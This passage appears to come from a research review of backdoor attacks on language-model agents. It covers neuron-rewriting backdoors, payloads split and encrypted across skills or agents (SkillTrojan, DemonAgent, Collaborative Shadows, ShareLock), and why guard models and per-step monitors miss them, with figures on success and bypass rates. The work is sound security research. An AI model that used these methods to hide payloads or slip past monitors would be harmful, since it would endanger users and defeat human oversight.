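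An attacker may be able to backdoor a model without training it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing ones that barely affected its normal output. The model then predicted the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs. In a 27-billion-parameter model, rewriting six neurons achieved a rate of 51% when the team fitted them on 23 examples and 83.7% when it used about 2,400. These tests used recorded runs, not live agents. The method would suit an employee who can change a company's model weights shortly before release, but it leaves traces in the weights that a detector can look for.

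### Ordinary later training leaves the backdoor in place

People who download a model often train it further, but this did not remove the backdoor in any of the experiments below. The figures are attack success rates, and those from Hu and colleagues are per try.

| Study and model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7 billion, retail | Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
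| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, path | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, planted string | The same | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Training changes a model in response to what it does on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in them, the payload never runs, so training does not penalise it. Even if the trigger did appear, a reward based only on completing the task would be no lower for an agent that also leaked data.

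Hu and colleagues found that clean training can even make a backdoor activate more often. Right after pretraining, their largest model responded to the path trigger with the payload in only 3.8% of tries, because it had not yet learned the format agents use to receive requests and give commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and raised the rate to 48.7%, so testing only the base model would have understated the danger.

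Boisvert and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning in their second threat model, the backdoored base model. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of τ-Bench's airline tasks and 100% of web tasks. But the base models were trained with poison rates of 50% and 25%, many times what the attack requires. The test is realistic for an attacker who publishes a model and can choose such rates, but it doesn't show that a backdoor planted with less poison would survive equally well. The reinforcement-learning result in the table is better evidence on that point, since it started from a model trained with 5% poison.

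Syros and colleagues used the later training as part of the attack. Planting the backdoor had made the models worse at coding, so they used reinforcement learning to improve them again. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, then rose to 35.6%. The larger model's score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%, mostly because it ran out of time more often. The paper's claim that backdoored models can outperform clean ones therefore depends on the smaller model, and it compares a model that received extra training with one that did not.

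If training doesn't remove the backdoor, a developer can still try to detect it. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless web task, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples that defined "normal" for the detector, which were mostly general tool calls, while the test used airline tasks. That explanation is weaker for the web tasks, where the normal examples came from the same environment as the test. Methods designed specifically to find or remove a backdoor have done better in other settings.

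### Why it matters where the trigger appears

The pretraining study's figures were 92.7% for a trigger in the user's request and 10.5% for one planted in other text, but the trigger's location may not explain the whole gap. The triggers themselves differed, since the path in the user's request is a natural phrase with many variants and the planted string is fixed and unusual. The tasks differed too. Requests with the path were about setting up machines, where downloading and running a script is a plausible next step. Tasks with the planted string were things like checking files or disks, and the team deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

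One of the study's checks suggests that the trigger's position was not the main cause. Hu and colleagues moved the rare string from the attached text to a random position in the task itself. At least one of 32 tries succeeded in 12.5% of cases, hardly different from 10.5% before the move. A more likely explanation is that the model chooses its next action from the whole context, so anything in the context that calls for a different action weakens the trigger's effect. The effect would be weakened less when the payload resembles what the user asked for.

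Zeng and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when they tested how easily a simple classifier could tell triggered from untriggered contexts using a model's internal state. The classifier recognised triggers more easily in the agent's own text or a tool's output than in the request. It did better than chance even when the context stopped just before the trigger, so it was relying partly on the surrounding text. This again suggests that the difference comes from the context around the trigger rather than its position.

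The harness is part of that context. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned runs with Claude Code, then ran the same models in other harnesses. The smaller model's success rate fell from 97% in Claude Code to 74% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. The larger model's fell from 91% to 77% in Pi and 63% in Codex. The drop was largest in Codex, which expects shell commands in a different form.

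Where the trigger appears also determines who has to act. A date in the standing instructions activates the backdoor for every user at once without the attacker's help, and a tester who never changes the date will miss it. A path in the user's request also works without the attacker's help, but only against people who have such paths. A rare string in a web page or file works only if the attacker can get the agent to read it.

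An attacker can also combine conditions. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues trained the models to run the payload only if the trigger was present and the harness offered a tool specific to Claude Code. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never succeeded. A security team that tested the model in a different harness would therefore have missed the backdoor, even if it knew the exact trigger.

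## How is a payload split across calls that look harmless?

SkillTrojan divides a payload among the tools of a skill and encrypts the fragments. It has the most detailed results of any attack in this section. Feng and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### How the fragments come together

One of the team's example skills helps an agent answer questions from a database of patient records. Its scripts read the database's structure, build a query, format the result and check it. With a tampered version installed, a triggered run could go like this:

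1. The user's request contains the trigger. The attacker has changed the skill's instructions so that a triggered request makes the agent more likely to call all four scripts.
2. The first three scripts do their advertised work. Each one also adds a fragment to its result.
3. The harness records these results, as it does with every tool call.
4. The last script checks the answer, then looks through the run's earlier results for fragments.
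5. If it finds them all, it restores the program and runs it. If one is missing, nothing happens.
6. The agent gives the user a correct answer.

In SkillTrojan, the payload executes only after a run has produced all N fragments, and the order of the calls does not matter. A run without the trigger produces no fragments, so its results look the same as those of a benign skill.

No single tool result contains the harmful program, but the package does. The attacker has no access to the user's machine after installation, so the skill must include the fragments, the code that joins them and anything needed to decrypt them. A reviewer who recognised the mechanism could recover the payload without running the skill. As with BadSkill, the attack hides the payload's contents much better than the fact that the skill will run one.

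The trigger is a phrase in the user's request. Feng and colleagues inserted this phrase themselves in their tests. In practice, an attacker would need to choose a phrase that some users already write or find a way to insert one into their requests.

### How often SkillTrojan works

The main test is a database task. The agent receives a clinical question, writes a query with the skill's tools and runs it. A language model then judges whether the result matches the expected one. Feng and colleagues used a marker and a visible side effect to confirm that the payload had run. They tested the untampered skills on only four models. All rates in the table are percentages.

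| Model | Clean accuracy, no skills | Clean accuracy, untampered skills | Clean accuracy, tampered skills | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | – | 89.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.7 | – | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.5 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 64.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | – | 90.7 | 64.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 62.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1 | – | 82.7 | 57.3 |
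| GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | – | 68.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 26.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the 97.2% result for GPT-5.2, which is more than 20 points above the next highest. The median is 64.2%, so with a typical model in this test, the payload failed to run on about a third of triggered requests.

Feng and colleagues argue that the attack is more reliable with a more capable model, because the model is more likely to complete the chain of calls. The weakest model has the lowest attack success rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest accuracy with the tampered skills and only a middling attack success rate. They don't say whether Claude skipped a script, rewrote a result or noticed something odd.

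The paper also compares SkillTrojan with five attacks that work through text the agent reads. SkillTrojan succeeded more often than all five on eight of the nine models, but on four of the eight it led the next-best attack by less than five percentage points. On the ninth model, Qwen3-VL, two of the five attacks did better. The large lead that the paper emphasises, 97.2% against 58.3%, is again the result for GPT-5.2.

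The attack also worked outside databases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it succeeded in 63.9% of triggered cases with Qwen3-Coder, 66.4% with GLM-4.7 and 92.8% with GPT-5.2. When the trigger was absent, all three models solved about as many tasks as they did without the skills.

On another coding benchmark, Feng and colleagues ran the attack in four agent harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, with five models. Success ranged from 63.5% to 100%, but for any one model it varied by less than six percentage points between harnesses. The backdoored coding models in *Kerkoporta* were far more sensitive to the harness, probably because SkillTrojan's payload is in ordinary scripts, which do the same thing in any harness that runs them.

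In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) independently rebuilt SkillTrojan for 18 tasks from another benchmark and ran it on four open models. The attack succeeded in 13 tasks with Muse Glimmer, 9 and 8 with two Gemma 4 models, and 1 with Qwen3.8-27B. The results again depended heavily on the model, though the rates are rough because there were so few tasks, and the team had to adapt the attack.

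### Why three fragments worked better than more or fewer

Feng and colleagues tested different numbers of fragments with GPT-4o mini and found the highest success rate with three. Clean accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

Splitting a payload into more fragments means the agent has to make more specific calls in one run, and missing any of them stops the payload. Suppose the agent has an independent 90% chance of making each call. A payload with three fragments needs four calls, including one for the final script that collects them, and the agent makes all four in 66% of runs (0.9⁴). With eight fragments, it makes all nine calls in 39% of runs (0.9⁹).

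By this calculation, a single fragment would be the best choice, so something else must lower the success rate when there are few fragments. According to Feng and colleagues, using fewer fragments makes each one larger and leaves more strange text in each result, so the agent is more likely to skip the final script or rewrite the results. They did not measure this effect separately, and the best number of fragments might differ for another model.

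CompoSkill, another attack that Chen and colleagues rebuilt on the same 18 tasks, spreads the harm over several skills, each of which can pass a scan by itself. The need for a complete set was an even greater obstacle for this attack. It succeeded in 10 tasks with Muse Glimmer, but in only 2 and 0 with the Gemma models, because the agent rarely used the skills in the necessary combination.

Triggered runs of SkillTrojan also made slightly more tool calls than clean ones, though the number stayed within the normal range for complicated questions.

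### Why clean accuracy rose

Feng and colleagues found that, with seven of the nine models, the agent answered more ordinary questions correctly when it had the tampered skills than when it had no skills. The largest gain was 16.3 points, for GPT-5.2. The agent improved because the skills are useful for the task, not because of the backdoor.

All four models tested with untampered skills did better with them than with the backdoored versions, by 1.9 to 6.0 points. The paper describes the altered instructions as equivalent to the originals when no trigger is present, but a drop on all four models suggests that they are not quite equivalent. GPT-5.2, which had the highest success rate, was not among the four, so the backdoor's effect on its performance is unknown.

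A user who compares the agent before and after installation will usually see an improvement, but a defender who has the original skill may notice that the backdoored copy performs worse. An original often exists because the team built its more than 3,000 backdoored skills from popular packages on a public marketplace.

### What the guard models and the pattern check found

Feng and colleagues sampled about 500 skills and used two guard models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, to label each one as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard labeled 98.2% of the SkillTrojan packages safe, compared with 100% of the untampered versions. For Llama Guard, the rates were 99.4% and 99.6%. Llama Guard flagged about three in 500 attack skills and about two in 500 harmless ones, a difference too small to usefully tell them apart.

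When the team removed both the encryption and the splitting, so that the guards could read the harmful program, Qwen3Guard classified only 3.4% of the attack skills as safe, and Llama Guard only 2.8%. But the team removed both at once, so the test can't show which one had hidden the program from the guards. A program that was encrypted but not split might have passed just as often.

The result is also weak evidence about dedicated skill scanners. Both guards are general models that label prompts and replies, while a scanner can check specifically for code that decrypts something and then runs it.

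A much cruder check did better on the running agent. It searched intermediate tool results for a common text pattern and flagged 78% of them in the default setting. When Feng and colleagues changed how the skill encrypts its fragments, the check flagged only 21%. The attack's success rate barely changed (54.3% before and 54.6% after), so an attacker can switch encryption methods without making the attack less effective.

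These rates are per result, and a run contains several. If three results contain fragments and the check flags each one independently, it raises at least one alarm in 99% of runs at the higher rate and in about half of them at the lower rate. How useful this is depends on how often the check also flags harmless results. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and legitimate tools also return encoded data, such as images.

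### DemonAgent and an audit that came after the attack

*DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 100% and a detection rate of 0% on each of 14 groups of tasks with each of three models (GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-14B).

The attacker in this study has more control than SkillTrojan's, both poisoning the tools and entering requests designed to make the agent call them in the right order. In the study's own benchmark, about a fifth to two thirds of the available tools contained fragments. The attack also needs a component that reads the agent's memory when the task ends, joins the fragments and executes them. An attacker who could install that component could already run code inside the agent's program.

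The audit took place after each run, when the payload had already run, so even a perfect audit would only have helped with the cleanup. GPT-4o read the agent's memory and the results of the run, and people then reviewed whatever it had flagged. As the paper describes it, this review could remove a false alarm but could not find an attack that GPT-4o had missed. The detection rate is the share of backdoored tasks in which the audit found something suspicious.

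The auditor could not see the tools' code. It also could not see the payload fragments, because the tools wrote only harmless-looking placeholders to the memory. The attack kept the real fragments in a separate temporary table and deleted it at the end.

The auditor's instructions also made detection harder by stating that all tool calls and results were fictitious and that the execution logic had no problems, although they did ask GPT-4o to look for suspicious code and symbols that seemed out of place. An auditor without those assurances, or one with access to the tools' code, might have done better. The 0% result therefore applies to one auditor with a limited view and doesn't show that the attack is undetectable.

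In the audit, GPT-4o did flag the harmful code every time the team put it into memory without disguising or splitting it. It also flagged many runs of older attacks, such as BadAgent.

*DemonAgent* tests the effects of encryption and splitting separately, which the SkillTrojan scan did not. Encryption alone brought detection down to 0%, so at least against this audit, an attacker with good encryption did not need to split the payload to stay hidden. Splitting did lower detection when the disguise was weaker or absent.

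Splitting also helped keep ordinary users from setting off the payload by accident. Zhu and colleagues count 325 possible sequences of calls for an agent with five tools, if it uses each tool at most once. If three of the tools each contain a complete payload, only 4 sequences (1.2%) are harmless. If the three tools instead contain the parts of a single payload, which must appear in a fixed order, 296 sequences (91%) are harmless. Real agents don't choose sequences at random, so these percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

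The uniform 100% and 0% results also warrant some caution because the main results tables don't give the number of tasks behind each percentage. Some of the task-completion rates, such as 87.5% and 71.4%, would fit groups of eight and seven tasks. If the groups were that small, 0% in one group would be weak evidence, though 0% in every group is stronger.

### Collaborative Shadows spreads the fragments among several agents

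In a multi-agent system, a manager agent divides a task among other agents that have their own tools and memories. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) distribute fragments of the payload among the tools of such a system. Each agent that calls a poisoned tool stores a fragment in its own memory, so no single memory has to contain the whole payload.

Before the run, the attacker poisons the tools. The attacker then writes the request and adds a subtask that directs the agent with the sensitive data to a particular poisoned tool. After the run, the attacker searches the memories of all agents, puts the fragments together and executes the result. Someone with that much access could probably read much of the data in the memories without a backdoor.

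The team tested five models on two benchmarks with 100 tasks each. One benchmark had database tasks, and the other required agents to divide up research, analysis, engineering and reporting. The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, and the agents' accuracy on the original tasks changed by no more than five points.

On a harder benchmark, attack success fell to between 51.4% and 77.1%. The agents often failed the main task, which Zhu and colleagues say the system had to complete before reaching the added subtask. The accuracy figures are consistent with a total of 119 tasks, but the attack success rates are consistent with only 70. The study defines the success rate as a share of "initiated attacks", so the rate seems to exclude some tasks.

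When the team poisoned the tools but left the original requests unchanged, the attack's success rate was close to zero, so accidental activation is unlikely. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can submit requests to someone else's system, not to one who waits for an ordinary user to trigger the attack.

The study tested no defence, so it gives no detection rate. Its "over 95%" figure measures how reliably the attack works.

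### When the hidden part is an instruction

The hidden part can be an instruction to the model instead of a program. An instruction has no effect unless the model recovers and follows it, whereas a program runs once a script starts it, regardless of the model's output.

*ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides an instruction among the descriptions of several tools, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The attack uses secret sharing, a method in which a set number of shares restores the secret and fewer reveal nothing. It can therefore survive the loss of some tools, whereas SkillTrojan fails if one fragment is missing. A later update to the tool server adds the trigger that leads the model to reassemble the instruction.

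ShareLock succeeded in more than 90% of cases on average across four scenarios and two client programs. Detectors that read tool descriptions caught it less often than they caught attacks that put the whole instruction into one description.

Chen and colleagues put an encrypted instruction into a skill's SKILL.md file and let the agent decipher it, usually with another skill's help. They tested two versions, with one and two layers of encryption, on eight models and 139 cases. The success rate ranged from 1.4% to 47.5% with one layer and from 0% to 40.3% with two.

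Many of the models deciphered the instruction but did not act on it. With two layers, GPT-6 Sol recovered the complete instruction in 94.2% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 29.5%. With one layer, Qwen3.8-27B recovered it in 78.4% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 5.8%. In some of the two-layer runs, Qwen recognised the partly deciphered text as a prompt injection and stopped.

The team had shortened the skills' instructions for the test, which favoured the attack. When four open models received the original, longer skills with the two-layer version, the highest success rate was 8.6%. The longer text may have drawn the models' attention away from the encrypted lines, but the shortened skills also differed from the originals in other ways.

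Cisco's skill scanner flagged 6 of the 139 skills with one layer and 4 of the 139 with two layers. The SkillRisk scanner, which read only the SKILL.md file, flagged none. Both scanners examined the target skill without the other skills that the agent could use to decipher it.

### Success and bypass rates

The bypass rate in the table is the share of attack items that the check did not flag. Where a study ran several models, the table gives the success rate as a range. The rows have different denominators and attackers, so a higher number does not always mean a more dangerous attack.

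| Attack and source | Attack success rate | What the success rate counts | Check it faced | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrojan, Feng and colleagues | 26.7–97.2%, median 64.2% | Triggered database requests, nine models | Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on about 500 skills, before installation | 98.2% and 99.4% of skills |
| SkillTrojan with two kinds of encryption, Feng and colleagues | 54.3% and 54.6% | Triggered database requests, GPT-4o mini | Text-pattern check on intermediate tool results | 22% and 79% of results |
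| SkillTrojan rebuilt, Chen and colleagues | 5.6–72.2% | 18 tasks per model, four models | None | – |
| DemonAgent, Zhu and colleagues | 100% | Backdoored tasks in 14 groups, three models | GPT-4o reading the agent's memory after the run | 100% of tasks |
| Collaborative Shadows, Zhu and colleagues | 95–100% | 100 tasks on each of two benchmarks, five models | None | – |
| Collaborative Shadows on harder tasks, Zhu and colleagues | 51.4–77.1% | Initiated attacks, apparently 70 per model, five models | None | – |
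| ShareLock, Liu and colleagues | Above 90% on average | Four scenarios, two client programs | Detectors that read tool descriptions | Higher than for single-tool attacks |
| Encrypted instruction, one layer, Chen and colleagues | 1.4–47.5% | 139 cases per model, eight models | Cisco's scanner and SkillRisk, before installation | 95.7% and 100% of skills |
| Encrypted instruction, two layers, Chen and colleagues | 0–40.3% | 139 cases per model, eight models | Cisco's scanner and SkillRisk, before installation | 97.1% and 100% of skills |

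## Why can checks on single steps miss these attacks?

A per-step check can classify every call and output correctly and still miss an attack. With BadSkill, a defender can examine the whole classifier but doesn't know which request triggers the payload. With SkillTrojan, no single tool result contains a readable payload, and the evidence is in how the results fit together. More testing can help a defender find an unknown trigger, but it can't help a check that receives one fragment at a time, because the check's input doesn't contain the evidence.

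### How many tests it takes to find a trigger

Suppose a skill takes three fields with ten possible values each, and its backdoor activates for one combination. A tester who picks all three values at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. After n independent tests, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% after 100 tests, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 2,995. Each additional field makes the search about ten times longer.

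| Fields in the trigger | Chance per random test | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Most of the poisoned BadSkill skills use two parameters. If each had ten values, about 300 random tests would probably set off the payload, and an automated test could manage that many. Trying each of the 100 combinations once would be better, because it would be certain to include the trigger.

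These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the tester knows the fields and their values, tries rare values as often as common ones, and notices when the payload runs. If the tester replays real requests instead, and each of three trigger values independently appears in 1% of them, only one request in a million contains all three. The tester would then need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including one that does. With free text, there is no short list of values to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

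Once one test has activated a trigger like BadSkill's, the tester can easily find which fields it depends on by changing one field at a time and checking whether the payload still runs. In the example, three more tests would show that all three fields matter.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can also leave almost no chance of a test triggering the backdoor by accident. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company may have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few of the last digits of the requested amount, and a random sample is very unlikely to contain an application altered this way.

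The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a procedure to the model that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the procedure overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model answers as before. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

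The first theorem is that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can tell from the original by querying the model, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

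This theorem covers a tester who can only send inputs and read answers. Someone who examines the model's internals might recognise the verification procedure, because the construction is not designed to hide it. But without the key, even that person could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second theorem covers a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a source they have tampered with. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one built with genuine random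 numbers.

Anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can trigger that backdoor too, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret change to any input. Language models also differ from these networks because training changes their initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. The theorems therefore establish that undetectable backdoors are possible, but not that the backdoors in the previous sections are undetectable.

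Most of those backdoors come from poisoned training examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning cannot give an attacker the same advantage. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples labeled "trigger" or "no trigger", and the model learns to tell them apart on new inputs.
2. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn the trigger rule from labeled examples.
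3. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

A rule too hard for any efficient procedure to learn therefore can't enter a model through labels. Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position. The attackers' models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and neither side did better than guessing on it.

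BadSkill's classifier learns its trigger from labeled examples, so the argument should largely apply to it. The argument does not apply to Zeng and colleagues' method, which rewrites neurons directly. It also does not apply to a 2024 construction that Kaneko discusses, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

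The defender still needs to find triggered examples. In the three-field example, random testing produces one per 1,000 tests on average. Kaneko also tried a method that searches a model for likely triggers, using backdoors that required between one and ten strings to appear together. The examples it found were good enough for backdoors with up to eight strings. With three or more strings, though, the defender needed about three times as many examples as when the labels came from the true rule. With ten strings, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact output as its target, which a real defender seldom knows.

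### When every step is safe but the run is not

A split payload defeats a per-step check for a different reason. Each step can seem reasonable by itself, while the steps together cause harm. This can happen even when nobody is attacking. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds in a working file, and sends a message through an external email service. The message includes the raw customer data as well as the summary, so the steps together leak personal data, although each one seems reasonable for the task.

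They write a run as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is its result. Safety drift occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every t, but τ as a whole violates a safety property.

Whether a check catches the attack depends largely on the context it receives. If it receives only the call that sends the message, it has no grounds for rejecting it. If it receives the whole run so far, it can compare the message with the customer data the agent read earlier and may reject the last step. That makes it a whole-run check, even though it returns its verdict one step at a time.

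Dhodapkar and Pishori also measured the problem in 357 runs of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, mostly with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet as the agent. On 72 test runs, a language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Giving it the three most recent actions raised both rates, to 57.9% and 47.1%. Their own monitor, which tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone, caught 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs.

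The comparison favours the study's monitor, because the rules that define its risk levels also define what counts as a violation. The monitor also had access to the task type, which is nearly enough on its own to identify violations. Across all 357 runs, flagging every data-handling and communication task without checking any steps would have caught 97% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The labels are also rough, since they record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether it had removed the sensitive parts. The study's definition is useful, but its figures are little help in estimating how much a check gains from following the whole run.

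### An example with two coin flips

A smaller example shows exactly how the evidence is lost. Suppose two steps of a run each return a 0 or a 1. In clean runs, the two bits are independent coin flips. In attacked runs, the first bit is a coin flip and the second is always its opposite.

| First bit, second bit | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 25% | 50% |
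| 1, 1 | 25% | 0% |

Each bit is 1 half the time in both clean and attacked runs. Any rule that uses only one bit therefore flags the same share of clean runs as of attacked runs, even with a more powerful model or a million more examples.

A check that receives both bits can compare them. One differing pair is weak evidence of an attack, because the bits also differ in half of all clean runs. But if a run contains 20 such pairs, the check can flag it when the bits differ in all 20. This catches every attacked run and flags a clean run with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

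The defender does have to know which bits to compare and what relation to look for. If the defender tries 1,000 such relations and flags the run when any of them holds for all 20 pairs, the false-alarm rate could be up to about one in 1,000. That is still low, but real tool results can be related in far more ways than two bits can, including every way of encoding a program.

Combining the verdicts of a per-step check is a form of whole-run check. Suppose the check flags every 1 it receives, and the defender stops a run if at least one step of a pair is flagged. That rule stops 75% of clean runs and 100% of attacked ones, so the two verdicts together help detect attacks even though neither does alone. Stopping the run only when exactly one step is flagged lowers the false-alarm rate to 50%, and applying this rule to 20 pairs gives the one-in-a-million test again. This works because each verdict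 reveals the value of its bit. If a guard model labels both bits "safe" whatever their values, combining its verdicts doesn't help detect attacks.

### Secret sharing

Cryptographers have known the general form of this result since *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced secret sharing, the method ShareLock uses to divide a hidden instruction. The method splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 reveal nothing. Shamir wanted to protect cryptographic keys. One of his examples is a company that requires three executives to sign a cheque, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

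With k = 2, the method hides the secret in a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and calculate with remainders after division by 11, so that 11 counts as 0 and 15 as 4. Choose a random slope, say 4. The line is q(x) = 7 + 4x, and the pieces are its values at x = 1 and x = 2:

- q(1) = 11, which counts as 0
- q(2) = 15, which counts as 4

Someone who has only the first piece knows that the secret plus the slope equals 0. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one slope makes this true, and all slopes were equally likely, so the piece gives no information about the secret. Someone with both pieces can subtract them to get the slope, 4, and then work back to x = 0 to get the secret, 0 − 4 = −4, which counts as 7.

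For larger k, the line becomes a curve described by a polynomial of degree k − 1. Any k points determine the curve, but for every possible secret, exactly one curve passes through any given k − 1 points. The theorems on undetectable backdoors assume that the defender's computing power is limited, but here even a defender with unlimited computing power could not recover the secret from fewer than k pieces.

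An attacker can divide a payload in the same way. A check that receives fewer than k fragments has no information about what the payload does. SkillTrojan uses encryption to get a similar effect, as long as the check doesn't also have the package.

### Noticing a fragment without reading it

Shamir's proof covers only what a piece reveals about the secret, not whether the piece looks like normal tool output. A piece is a random number, and a long string of random characters at the end of a weather report is odd whether or not anyone can decode it. A per-step check can't determine what the text does from a single fragment, but a check for text that a weather tool doesn't normally return may flag it immediately. The pattern check on SkillTrojan's tool results worked in this second way.

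In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a rebuilt version of Collaborative Shadows. Each poisoned tool returned its normal result followed by a slice of an encrypted program. No slice was readable on its own, but each made the result longer and more random than usual. A detector given only the current tool result detected the attack about as often as one given the whole run so far. Guard models that look for bad behaviour did poorly on the same runs because the agents were behaving normally.

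The team then rewrote the encrypted slices as ordinary English words. This removed the random characters but made the affected results about a third longer than clean ones, so the detectors could still identify many of them by length. The earlier steps helped overall only when the detectors could not use length either, and then only in one of the two tool environments and mostly not in the other. The team rewrote these slices in recorded runs, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would react to reading them.

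An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing tools whose normal output already looks random. If a tool normally returns a fresh random code at every call, an attacker can replace the code with one of Shamir's pieces, and a check that receives only that result cannot detect the replacement. The bits in the coin-flip example are also random in clean runs. With most tools, the attacker has to disguise the piece as plausible output, which may not have much room for it.

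### Fragments that resemble ordinary output

How well a per-step check can do therefore depends on how much fragments differ from normal output, and Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, turned this into a limit that holds for any check. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε for what the check receives at a single step, then

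detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε.

The best possible check flags exactly the texts that are more common among fragments than in normal output, and its advantage equals the distance. If the distance is 2 percentage points and a check wrongly flags 5% of normal results, it can catch at most 7% of fragments. In the coin-flip example, the distance for either bit is zero.

Running such a check at every step and stopping at the first alarm may not help much. Hu and Wang show that the share of attacked runs detected this way can't exceed the sum of the false-alarm rates and distances across all steps. With ten steps, each with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a distance of 2 percentage points, the check would catch at most 30% of attacked runs and could stop up to 10% of clean ones.

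The limit applies to a particular view, meaning the form in which the check receives a step. The same fragment can look normal in one view and suspicious in another. In one of Hu and Wang's experiments, the fragments were plain slices of Python code inside ordinary reports. A per-step check based on word statistics did no better than chance, but a simple test for code-like text identified every fragment. Hu and Wang acknowledge this and rely on a second experiment, which used a trained detector of malicious instructions. That detector still flagged many fragments when the attacker had only split the payload, but it did no better than chance when the fragments also resembled normal tool results.

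The experiments don't measure the distance, so they can't show that a better check on the same view would also have failed. The theorem guarantees failure only where the distance is small.

A check can miss an attack even when it receives every fragment. On one set of 50 attacks, a monitor that received all the fragments in their disguised form blocked none, while one that was also given the type of encoding blocked all 50. A defender would not normally know the encoding in advance, so Hu and Wang treat the second result as an upper limit, not a usable defence. The coin-flip example presents the same difficulty when the defender has both bits but doesn't know to compare them.

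### Assembly outside the log

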